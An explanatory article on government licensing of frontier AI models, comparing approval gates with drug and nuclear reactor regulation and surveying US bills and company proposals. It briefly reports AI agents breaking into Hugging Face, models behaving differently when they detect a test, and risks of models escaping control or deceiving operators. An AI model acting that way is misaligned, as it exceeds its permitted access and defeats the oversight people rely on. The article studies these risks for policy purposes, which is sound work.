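# Government approval for releasing, changing and restarting frontier AI models

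## What a government approval gate is

A government approval gate is a rule that bars a company from taking a specified step until a public authority approves it. Drug makers and reactor builders work under such rules. Since 2023, lawmakers, researchers and several AI executives have proposed approval gates for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. How near depends on the definition; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art. The permission is called a license. It usually carries conditions, and the authority can usually withdraw it.

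Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, were early supporters of licensing requirements and spoke in favour of them before the US Senate. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists both, along with a bipartisan licensing framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. Congress has not acted on any of these proposals. In late November 2026, according to Jonathan Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the emerging rules, several states had laws on safety plans, incident reports or audits, but the federal bills had not become law. The White House still held back individual models that year by other legal means.

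### How a frontier model is made and used

A model begins with a training run. The developer passes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and audio through a large network of simple computing units and adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. These strengths are stored as numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

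Developers then retrain the model, alternating between further training on narrower material and testing until it does what they want. They keep updating it after release because this is far cheaper than repeating the first run. Since early 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from later training and from giving a model more computing time per question. A gate that covered only the first run would miss much of what makes a model capable.

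Use also comes in stages. Staff first use the model inside the company (internal deployment), and chosen customers or testers may then get a limited preview. Public release usually means a hosted service, in which the model stays on the company's machines and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can still change the model, switch it off or block a user. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall open weights, and their safeguards are easier to remove. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also points out that there is then no company in which to place a supervisor.

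A model can move from one of these stages to another without anybody deciding that it should. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023 and whose weights it shared only with researchers who applied. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of the terms, which made the limited release permanent.

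### From voluntary testing to approval

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before proceeding, then uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The EU AI Act and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 do not meet this definition because neither combines required testing with a regulator's power to refuse. The Act requires companies to assess certain high-risk uses against standards before deployment, and the order required developers to report some test results to the government.

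A quick way to place any scheme is to suppose that the authority does nothing at all, and ask what happens to the model.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the step | When outsiders come in | If the authority stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary testing | The developer, which also decides whether to submit to tests | Before release, by invitation | The step goes ahead |
| Notification | The developer, after telling the authority | Before the step, without a power to refuse | The step goes ahead, at once or after a fixed wait |
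| Self-certification | The developer, by declaring that it meets a standard | Afterwards, if someone checks the declaration | The step goes ahead and the declaration stands |
| Audit | The developer, with an outside auditor judging its practices | On a schedule | The step goes ahead; the auditor's findings remain |
| Liability after harm | The developer; a court judges the results | After someone is hurt | The step goes ahead; victims can still sue |
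| Approval gate | Developer and authority, each with a veto | Before the step | The step does not happen |

The United States has or plans something at most of these levels. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 sets up formally voluntary testing: developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the text rules out reading the order as mandatory licensing. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise" because the White House used export controls against a company that had gone ahead. Cato opposes licensing but considers the informal version worse in some respects, since a statute would at least provide for published reasons and a right of appeal. Biden's reporting requirement, the nearest federal example of notification, was rescinded on January 20, 2025, according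 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

California's transparency law, in force since January 2026, is close to self-certification: large developers publish their own safety frameworks and must report critical incidents. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further in the same direction. Its text, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The Frontier Act*, would require licenses for the outside verifiers who assess developers, but not for the models. A current example of liability is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, brought after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, an incident the state's attorney general described as one of 80, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

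Recent bills don't fit neatly into these categories, and they differ most in what happens when the government doesn't respond. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar, contains a full gate. Companies would need authorization to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Without a deadline clause, a model would therefore stay unreleased while its application went unanswered. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more. Deployment would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes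 Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under a draft circulated by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, release would go ahead unless the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to halt it. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the test is a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

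### Three steps and two signatures

An approval gate can apply to releasing a model, modifying it, or restarting it after a halt. A rule on release has to specify whether it means a preview, a hosted service or open weights, since these differ greatly in how far anyone can undo them. Modification matters because fine-tuning (further training on selected data) or new tools can change what a model is able to do. Carpenter and Ezell count deciding when a changed model becomes a new one among the hardest questions for any AI regulator. The Gottheimer bill covers such changes with the phrase "substantial modifications". A restart comes after something has gone wrong or seemed likely to, so somebody has to judge whether the repair is good enough. When Anthropic's Claude Fable returned to the public in 2026 after weeks offline, the company and the White House had made that judgement in private talks.

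Some proposals would put a check even earlier. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a license for development as well as deployment, because staff and hired testers use a model before its release and thieves can steal it then. In an outline of November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked for compulsory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and for government power to block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

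Under a true approval gate, both the developer and the regulator must agree before a model is released, changed or restarted, so either can block the step alone. The regulator's approval permits the step but never requires it, so a company that has lost confidence in its own model may hold it back even with a license. After a halt, both must agree to restart the model, whichever of them stopped it. The Gottheimer bill is weaker because it requires only the developer's agreement and no timely objection from the government, so a step could go ahead because an overworked agency missed the deadline.

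Requiring a regulator's approval as well as the developer's can stop more dangerous models, but it also holds back more safe ones. Suppose, using invented error rates, that a developer would wrongly pass 10 in 100 dangerous models and a regulator 20 in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both would pass only 2 in 100. If the developer would also wrongly hold back 5 in 100 safe models and the regulator 10, together they would hold back between 14 and 15. The reduction in dangerous releases depends on independence. A regulator that reads only the developer's own test file will tend to miss whatever the developer missed, and the number of dangerous models approved by both will rise from 2 back towards 10.

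### The case for and the case against

The case for a gate starts with who bears the harm. A company collects the revenue from a release, while much of the harm from, say, a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon would fall on people who never dealt with the company, and no later judgment would undo it. Anderljung and colleagues add that dangerous abilities can appear without the developer noticing, and that a released model can be copied and run for a tiny fraction of what it cost to make. Penalties after the event are poorly suited to such risks. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak observe that wealthy technology firms budget for fines each year, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the regulator has nothing to sell. Carpenter and Ezell also expect firms to run more tests when they face a stricter judge than themselves.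 The argument for a gate is strongest for models with open weights. For a hosted service, it has to rely on the risk that the model is stolen or does harm before anyone shuts it down.

The arguments against an approval gate are delay, weak evidence and concentrated power. A review delays useful models along with dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour government involvement, warn that it could also burden safety research and lock in poor early standards, and they would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. Test results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real deployment. Cato objects that whoever controls approval can punish a disfavoured company, and that regulated firms can come to steer the regulator, which economists call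 capture. The objection about evidence seems to me the least decisive, since a developer deciding alone relies on the same tests and has a motive to interpret them favourably. The objection about power is harder to answer, because the veto that makes a gate useful also makes it worth capturing.

### One model under three rules

A hypothetical company finishes training a model on March 1. It plans a hosted release on April 1 and publication of the weights on June 1. Its own tests show that the model refuses to help with cyberattacks. But the company has not tried a few days of extra training, which would remove the refusals and leave a capable tool for breaking into hospital networks.

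Under a notification rule, the company sends the authority its results on March 1. An alert official might ask about retraining, and the company might listen. If it does not, the official can stop the release only under some other law. The service opens on April 1. A shutdown would contain most of the damage only until June 1, and some law would have to allow someone to order it.

Under self-certification, whoever signs the declaration decides whether to go ahead. Suppose the standard requires a model to resist retraining, and the test for this is missing. An executive who will answer for a false declaration has a reason to ask for the test before signing, and this is the only point before April 1 at which the rule can have an effect. If she signs without it, the authority may check the declaration in May, find it false and force the service offline. A check in July would be too late to prevent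 the release of the weights.

With an approval gate, the company applies on March 1 and waits. The authority's testers retrain the model themselves, see the refusals disappear, and either refuse permission or allow the hosted service but forbid publication of the weights, all before any outsider has had the model. If the testers only read the company's file, they miss the flaw and the model is released with a license. If they run out of time, the outcome depends on the rule for when the authority doesn't answer. With a limit of 30 days plus another 30, the company may open the service on April 30. Under a strict co-signature rule, the company has to keep waiting, even if the model is harmless.

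All three rules here apply to release, so the company's own engineers can use the model for any purpose between March 1 and the opening of the service.

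## How drugs and nuclear reactors are licensed

In the United States, drug makers have needed government permission to sell a new medicine since 1938, and companies have needed a license to build a power reactor since the 1950s. Most proposed approval systems for AI copy parts of one system or the other.

The United States began requiring safety review of new drugs after a mass poisoning. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe*. The next year Congress required firms to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but gave the agency only 60 days to object. If it did nothing, the firm could sell the drug. The FDA reviewer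 Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects abroad, off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. In 1962 Congress extended the limit to 180 days, made firms prove that a drug works, and required the FDA's explicit approval before sale.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Before testing a new compound on people, a company must file an investigational new drug application. It contains the results of animal studies, a description of how the company makes the compound, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold, so the company doesn't need the agency's explicit approval at this stage. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, must separately approve the trial.

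Human testing then runs through three phases, for which the FDA's guide for patients gives typical figures. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people for several months, mainly to find a safe dose, and about 70 percent of drugs move on to Phase 2. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients for a few months to two years to look for side effects and early signs of benefit, and about a third of drugs move on. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years, and 25 to 30 percent of drugs pass. Phase 3 trials usually assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or existing treatment. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the drug.

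At those rates, 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through them. The industry association BIO found a similar figure, 7.9 percent, for trials between 2011 and 2020, with an average of 10.5 years from phase 1 to approval. Cost estimates depend on how they count failures. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues put the cost of each approved drug at $2.6 billion in 2013 dollars, including failed drugs and the return that investors gave up while waiting. Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion from the public accounts of companies behind 63 drugs.

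If phase 3 succeeds, the company files a new drug application with the results of all its trials, the proposed label and manufacturing details. FDA statisticians rerun the company's analysis on the patient data, and inspectors visit trial sites and factories. The agency may ask a committee of outside experts for a nonbinding vote. *Certified Safe* gives the review time as 6 to 10 months. For a wholly new compound, that period starts only after a 60-day check that the file is complete. The review time is a target for FDA staff, and the drug stays off the market if they miss it. If the FDA turns down the application, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies, and the company may try again.

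Applicants pay for much of this work. For fiscal 2027, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists a yearly program fee of $416,857 and a fee of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data. The application fee is less than half of one percent of even the lower cost estimate. According to the FDA's notice for 2026, program fees bring in 80 percent of the fee revenue and applications 20 percent, so most of the money does not depend on how many companies apply in a given year. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, puts the base revenue for 2027 at about $1.5 billion, nearly 6 percent more than in 2026.

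The FDA approves a drug for a specific use. The label names the disease, the dose, the patients who should avoid the drug and the known risks. The company may advertise only what the label covers, although doctors may prescribe the drug for other conditions. Accelerated approval lets some drugs for serious illnesses reach patients sooner, but the company must still complete further trials.

Monitoring continues after a drug goes on sale because trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one case. Companies must report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days. The FDA can demand more studies, restrict who gets the drug or withdraw its approval.

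### Licensing a reactor

A company needs approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds and operates a nuclear power plant. Under the older route, called Part 50 after its place in the federal regulations, the company gets a construction permit, builds the plant, and then applies for an operating license. This could leave an owner with a nearly finished plant and no permission to run it. In 1989 the NRC added Part 52, which offers a combined license for construction and operation, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. The NRC must still confirm that the plant matches what it licensed before the company loads fuel. Companies can also get a site approved in advance for later use, or choose a standard design that the NRC has already certified. Even so, 98 percent of the plants now operating were licensed under Part 50, according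 to *New Nuclear Reactor Licensing 101* by Third Way, a centre-left think tank.

The applicant's main evidence is a safety analysis report. It describes the site and the design, and includes calculations of whether the safety systems would keep the fuel cool and the radiation inside during possible accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe or the loss of outside electricity. Under Part 50, the applicant files a preliminary version for the construction permit and a final one for the operating license.

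Engineers then estimate how often things would go wrong, using a probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses outside power once in 25 years, that its backup generators all fail to start one time in 1,000, and that operators then fail to restore power in time one time in 10. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.001 by 0.1 gives a four-in-a-million chance per year of damaging the reactor core in this way. Engineers repeat this calculation for thousands of accident sequences and add up the results.

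The usual limits are one chance in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. A hundred reactors at the first limit would have one damaged core per century on average. The limits support a goal the NRC adopted in 1986, that a plant should add no more than a tenth of one percent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident, or to their existing risk of fatal cancer.

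The analysis required for an accident can also depend on how often it is expected to happen. In July 2026 the NRC's outside advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, described the agency's proposed cutoffs in *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). For events expected at least once in 10,000 years, the designer must use deliberately pessimistic assumptions and rely on safety-grade equipment. For less frequent events, down to once in a million years, realistic assumptions are enough. Rarer events need no analysis unless another rule requires it. Each event's frequency is taken from the upper end of its uncertainty range, so a poorly understood event is treated as more frequent than its best estimate. Applicants must also show "defense in depth", meaning several separate protections, in case one of the estimates is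 wrong.

The advisory committee, which Congress established in 1957, has traditionally examined applications and published its opinion. The law also requires the NRC to hold a public hearing before it issues a construction permit or combined license, even if nobody objects. Opponents who raise a specific, supported dispute can get a contested hearing, which works more like a trial.

### The reactor rules since 2025

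President Trump ordered a rewrite of this system on May 23, 2025. According to the White House's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), companies completed 133 reactors that the government authorized between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those authorized since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the commission for guarding against remote risks without regard to the downsides of its caution.

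The history of those two reactors, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, supports him only in part. The owners applied for licenses in March 2008 and received them in February 2012. Construction cost more than $30 billion, and the units entered service in July 2023 and April 2024. Building took about three times as long as licensing, although regulators can also slow construction by demanding changes. Cheap gas and weak growth in electricity demand also discouraged utilities from ordering plants.

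The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and one year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. The NRC may pause these deadlines only when the applicant fails to do its part. Because the NRC charges by the hour, the order enforces the deadlines by capping fees. The agency adopted such caps in June 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. The order does not grant a license automatically when the NRC misses a deadline.

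In March 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a licensing route for any type of reactor. The older rules assumed reactors cooled by ordinary water, so applicants with other designs had to ask for exemptions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and applications to cost possibly half as much. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) dropped the list of environmental findings that the presiding officer at a mandatory hearing had to make. The agency reasoned that the Atomic Energy Act requires a hearing but does not specify what findings must be made there.

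Contested hearings now have deadlines as well. The NRC rule published on November 3 makes the largest changes to the agency's hearing procedures since 2004 and applies to cases opened from December 3, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Past hearings often took years, but most new reactors now fall on an 18-month track, simpler cases get 12 months, and the simplest get six. Hearings will also start as soon as the agency admits a dispute, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). That saves time, but opponents may have to argue before seeing the staff's conclusions.

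The NRC's independence has narrowed over the same period. Congress created the agency by splitting up a commission that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Trump's order restores part of the promotional role by requiring the NRC's mission to include "facilitating nuclear power", though it cites a 2024 law Congress passed with a similar aim. The order also required the NRC to rewrite its rules with the White House budget office and staff of the Department of Government Efficiency. A White House office now reviews the commission's rules before they are issued, as it does for ordinary departments. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

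A November 17 rule also reduces the advisory committee's role by ending the automatic referral of license renewals to it and its power to recommend new rules. The change takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless significant objections arrive, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee has been working with nine members, though the law allows 15.

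It is harder to tell whether the reviews have become less safe. The NRC says that applicants must meet the same standards as before. In October it let them reuse test data from reactors that the Energy Department or the military had authorized. Some commenters feared that this would bypass civilian review, but the NRC replied that it would still review each design independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Independent reviews need experienced staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency was losing its most senior people. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. The advisory committee supported the July proposal in general but warned that the breadth and speed of the rewrite could produce contradictions and new safety gaps.

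Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reports that in March 2026 officials said they were on target to finish the rewrite by November 23. Part of it still had to be proposed, including what the NRC called its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades. The episode is a reason to be cautious about relying on an agency's strictness when designing an approval process for AI models, because a president used an existing statute to change much of how the NRC works in 18 months.

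### What an AI gate could take from them

*Certified Safe* borrows most from a third industry, aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the manufacturer agree on the requirements for a design and the tests that will show it meets them. The manufacturer then tests prototypes on the ground and in flight, and may produce and sell the design once the FAA verifies the results.

In the AI version, a developer would need authorization before training any model above a compute threshold, which is a set number of training operations. The developer would have to describe the model, forecast its capabilities and show that its security measures work. Developer and regulator would write the list of requirements during training, and the tests would follow. A "deployment card" would then state how the developer could use the model. The check before training corresponds to a reactor's construction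 permit, and its main purpose is to prevent theft of the model's weights.

As evidence that this works, *Certified Safe* reports that only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. The figure excludes the 346 people who died in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 on Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which had a fatal flaw that the FAA's certification process missed. A mid-air collision over Washington killed another 67 people in January 2025, though air traffic rather than aircraft certification was at issue.

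Staged permission carries over to AI fairly well. A regulator could require consent before training, internal use, a preview or general release. But these stages would yield less information than drug trials do, because Phase 3 patients resemble the patients who will later take the drug, while customers chosen for a preview don't resemble the criminals who may use the model once it is public.

Drug and reactor companies must produce the evidence, and unresolved doubt counts against them. AI developers can reasonably bear the same burden of proof because they have the models, computers and specialists. *Certified Safe* warns that firms might report their experiments fraudulently. The FDA addresses that problem through inspections and access to raw data. An AI regulator would need access to the model itself and staff able to test it.

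The power to refuse approval matters partly because it gives companies a reason to share what they know. *Certified Safe* notes that AI developers know far more about their models than the government or the public does. The regulator must also be able to review the applications it receives. *Certified Safe* expects few of them, because a compute threshold would exclude all but the largest models, but it also gives a reason to doubt this. Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights, and by late 2023 Mistral-7B outperformed it with 7 billion. As methods improve, smaller training runs reach the same abilities, so regulators must either let some capable models go unreviewed or lower the threshold and review more applications.

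### Where the comparisons fail

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug-style approval would suit frontier AI badly. Their reasons are that regulators cannot easily define the product, nobody can put probabilities on some of the harms, harm may spread from one person or system to others, and many separate actors take part in building and deploying a model. They do not reject approval altogether, but they expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods before an approval requirement could work well.

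A general-purpose AI model is harder to define as a licensed product than a drug or a reactor. The FDA judges one compound at a stated dose for a stated disease, and the NRC judges one reactor design on one site. A general-purpose model has no list of uses, and what it can do depends on the tools and instructions customers give it. Regulators could license a model for certain uses only, but chatbots have no equivalent of the doctor who guards against a drug's misuse. Responsibility is also harder to assign. One company sponsors a drug application, whereas one firm may train a model, another may retrain it and a third may sell the service.

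Drug regulators can also count outcomes. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Statisticians get this limit by dividing three by the number of patients, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no cases would be less than one in 20. If a developer ran a million test prompts without a failure, the same arithmetic would put the failure rate below three in a million, but only if the tests were a random sample of later use. A low average failure rate offers little protection against someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person will keep rephrasing the request until a version works, and can then pass the wording to others.

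Randomized trials remain useful for narrower questions than how often a model would cause a catastrophe, which no ethical trial can measure. Researchers can give a model to one group of novices but not to another, then compare how far each gets with a laboratory task. The result shows how much that model helped those people at that task. The experiment may take longer than the developer wants to wait.

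Reactor regulators also have to guard against rare catastrophes, and they can estimate the risk without waiting for one because they understand how a reactor's parts behave. Physics predicts how fast fuel heats up, and decades of records show how often pumps and generators fail. AI evaluators have no comparable failure rates from which to calculate the chance of a catastrophe, and any rates they collected would be unreliable if the model behaved differently when it detected a test. Even in the nuclear industry, experience with one type of reactor applies only partly to others. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards pointed out in its July letter that the existing rules reflect the weaknesses of water-cooled reactors, and that meeting them may not be enough to make a reactor with a different coolant safe.

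AI models also change faster than drugs or reactors. A drug keeps the same molecule for as long as it is sold, and reactors run for decades, with rules for approving alterations. AI developers replace leading models within months, so an 18-month review, which is quick for a reactor, would last longer than many models stay on the market. The rules can also take years to write. Congress asked in 2019 for a licensing route suited to all reactor types, and the NRC finished it in 2026, almost two years early.

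Drugs and reactors also differ in who bears the risk. A drug mainly endangers the patients who hope to benefit from it, which is why the FDA can accept serious side effects in a cancer treatment. A reactor endangers neighbours who may not use its electricity, and a dangerous AI model could harm people much farther away. AI is therefore closer to reactors in the kind of harm it could cause, but closer to drugs in how regulators would gather evidence, because people learn the effects of both drugs and models more from experiment than from theory. For now, an AI regulator would have to judge risks to the wider public with weaker evidence than a drug trial provides.

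*Certified Safe* acknowledges much of this. It still favours an approval gate, but its most urgent recommendations are to improve evaluation methods, specify what makes a model ready for deployment, and track large training runs better. The paper and the sceptics agree that better tests are needed, but they differ over whether to design the gate now or wait for those tests.

| | New drug | Power reactor | Frontier AI model in the US |
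| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the permission covers | One compound for the uses on its label | One design at one site | No settled unit; a model changes with retraining and tools |
| First permission | Human trials, which may start after 30 days of silence | Construction permit or combined license | No licensing statute; *Certified Safe* proposes authorization before training |
| Main evidence | Randomized trials | Safety analysis report and probabilistic risk assessment | Capability tests and attempts to defeat safeguards |
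| Yardstick | Better outcomes than a comparison group, at acceptable risk | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | No agreed number |
| Review time | 6 to 10 months | At most 18 months under the 2025 order | 30 days, plus a possible 30, in the Gottheimer bill |
| If the regulator is late | The drug stays off the market | No license; fee caps limit what the NRC can charge | Under the Gottheimer bill, the developer may deploy |
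| Who pays | Applicant, by flat fee, plus yearly fees on approved products | Applicant, by the hour up to a cap | No fee system |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert committees, whose votes do not bind | Advisory committee and a compulsory public hearing | Mostly testers whom the developer admits |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly patients | Workers and neighbours | Potentially anyone |
| After approval | Side-effect reports, new studies, withdrawal | Inspections and license amendments | Frequent updates; nobody can recall open weights |

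## Proposed AI licensing laws and the laws passed instead

AI licensing entered American politics in the spring of 2023. In April, Jason Matheny of RAND told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. In May, Sam Altman, whose company would have needed a license, proposed in testimony a new agency that would license AI work above a certain capability level and could take licenses away. For example, he suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. *Certified Safe* quotes written answers in which he also supported risk assessments before deployment and compared such licenses to those in other high-risk industries.

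Senators Blumenthal and Hawley turned the idea into a short framework that September. A developer would get a license if it maintained programs for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting adverse incidents. The regulator could audit applicants. These conditions apply to the company rather than to any single model, so the license is more like a hospital's license than a drug's approval. Under that wording, a company that maintained all four programs might keep its license even if it released a model that turned out to be dangerous.

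A development license, which Anderljung and colleagues had discussed that July, is harder to design than a deployment license because the authority has to decide before the model exists. It can judge only the company's plans, forecasts and security.

### A complete licensing process on paper

*Certified Safe*, a 2024 paper by Cole Salvador, describes how a regulator might decide whether to approve the development and deployment of AI models. The regulator would be a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy. Any developer planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to apply for approval. No model had crossed that threshold when the paper came out. The regulator could also review a smaller project if its design was unusual.

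The developer first reports how much computing it plans to use, then applies for permission to train. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials reviews the application, which sets out the model's design, training data and training schedule. The developer must train in data centres with security suited to the attackers likely to want the model. Its safety measures must also be strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than expected.

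The capability forecasts in the application cover several points during training. Developers can make them because performance tends to rise predictably with computing and data, and because they can save and test unfinished versions of a model. If a developer forecasts a score of 40 to 50 percent on a hacking test at the halfway mark and the model scores 70, the developer must revise its later forecasts and may have to strengthen security. The board may stop the run if it would not have approved the revised forecast at the start. A developer therefore risks a pause if it forecasts too low and pays for security it doesn't need if it forecasts too high.

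The requirements that the two sides write during training should be as specific as possible, like those for aircraft. For example, a plane's emergency lighting must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Aircraft with new features must also meet special conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32. For a public chatbot, one requirement might be a low rate of harmful answers on a test of bias. If training produced a model that could browse the web on its own, the regulator might also require it to obey websites' rules for automated visitors.

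A model that fails any requirement gets no deployment card, and the developer may not release it. The regulator could also order a model's recall after release.

Writing the requirements is the weakest part of the plan. Nobody knows which score on which test would show that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, whereas engineers do know how long passengers need to leave a plane. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this problem and suggests that early requirements might rely more on broad principles than on exact scores. That is sensible, but it gives the board more discretion and makes its decisions harder for developers to predict.

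The plan also assumes that companies release a new generation of models every one or two years. They now release them faster, which leaves less time to negotiate a list of requirements for each one. Enforcement would also require inspectors inside the company. Without them, the paper notes, a developer could use an unapproved model internally or deploy a different model from the one the regulator examined.

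### Testing without a pass mark

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in September 2025 with a bill that defers licensing. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days. The program would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and companies would have to take part once they take steps to start the training run.

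A developer would have to join the program and give the department whatever it needed to run it, including code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a system without meeting these duties. The fine would be at least $1 million per day, with no maximum. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, so the ban would cover limited previews and publishing weights but not internal use.

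The department would run classified tests, including attacks by specialists as skilled as serious criminals or foreign agents. It would assess the risk that a system could escape control, deceive its operators, help an adversary make weapons or threaten critical infrastructure. The definition of losing control is so broad that it includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which could describe a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer.

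The developer would then receive a report on the risks, and the department would recommend ways to contain them. But the bill has no pass mark and gives the Energy Secretary no power to refuse a release because of the results, so a company that cooperated fully could deploy a model that did badly in every test. The Secretary could still request materials, and the company couldn't deploy the model until it supplied them. The bill also sets no deadline for testing and doesn't specify whether a company counts as having taken part while its tests are unfinished. A slow or hostile department might therefore hold up a release, and a court would probably have to decide whether that was legal.

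The program is partly a way to gather evidence for a licensing law. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on certification and licensing. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much broader draft bill includes a title on AI systems, and the section headings in that title match those of the program.

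### Should the tester be able to say no?

In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release, a kind of approval he had once recommended, would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI published a federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2, 2026. It would require CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the center had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would recommend changes but have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

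OpenAI's reason is that developers learn by releasing models in steps, and that good evaluation needs several sources of expertise instead of one gatekeeper. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a markup written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, shares the blueprint's title and assesses the proposal. Khan accepts the value of not placing a single government censor between a company and its public. She objects that in the worst cases, neither a published warning nor a later lawsuit would undo the harm.

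Khan also points out that the deadline would make the requirement weakest when CAISI had the most work. The House bill under discussion that June implied funding of about $100 million a year. She expects the main constraint to be the cost of experts whom AI companies also want to hire. She proposes either funding CAISI in line with its workload or replacing automatic permission with a limited extension. She adds that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves without waiting for a private industry of certified assessors to develop.

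The value of a government power to refuse approval depends on how often companies would ignore a published warning. For most faults, embarrassment and the threat of lawsuits might be enough to make a company heed the warning. Publication would work less well for biological and cyber risks, because officials may have to keep the most alarming details secret, and customers and investors can't react to findings they haven't seen.

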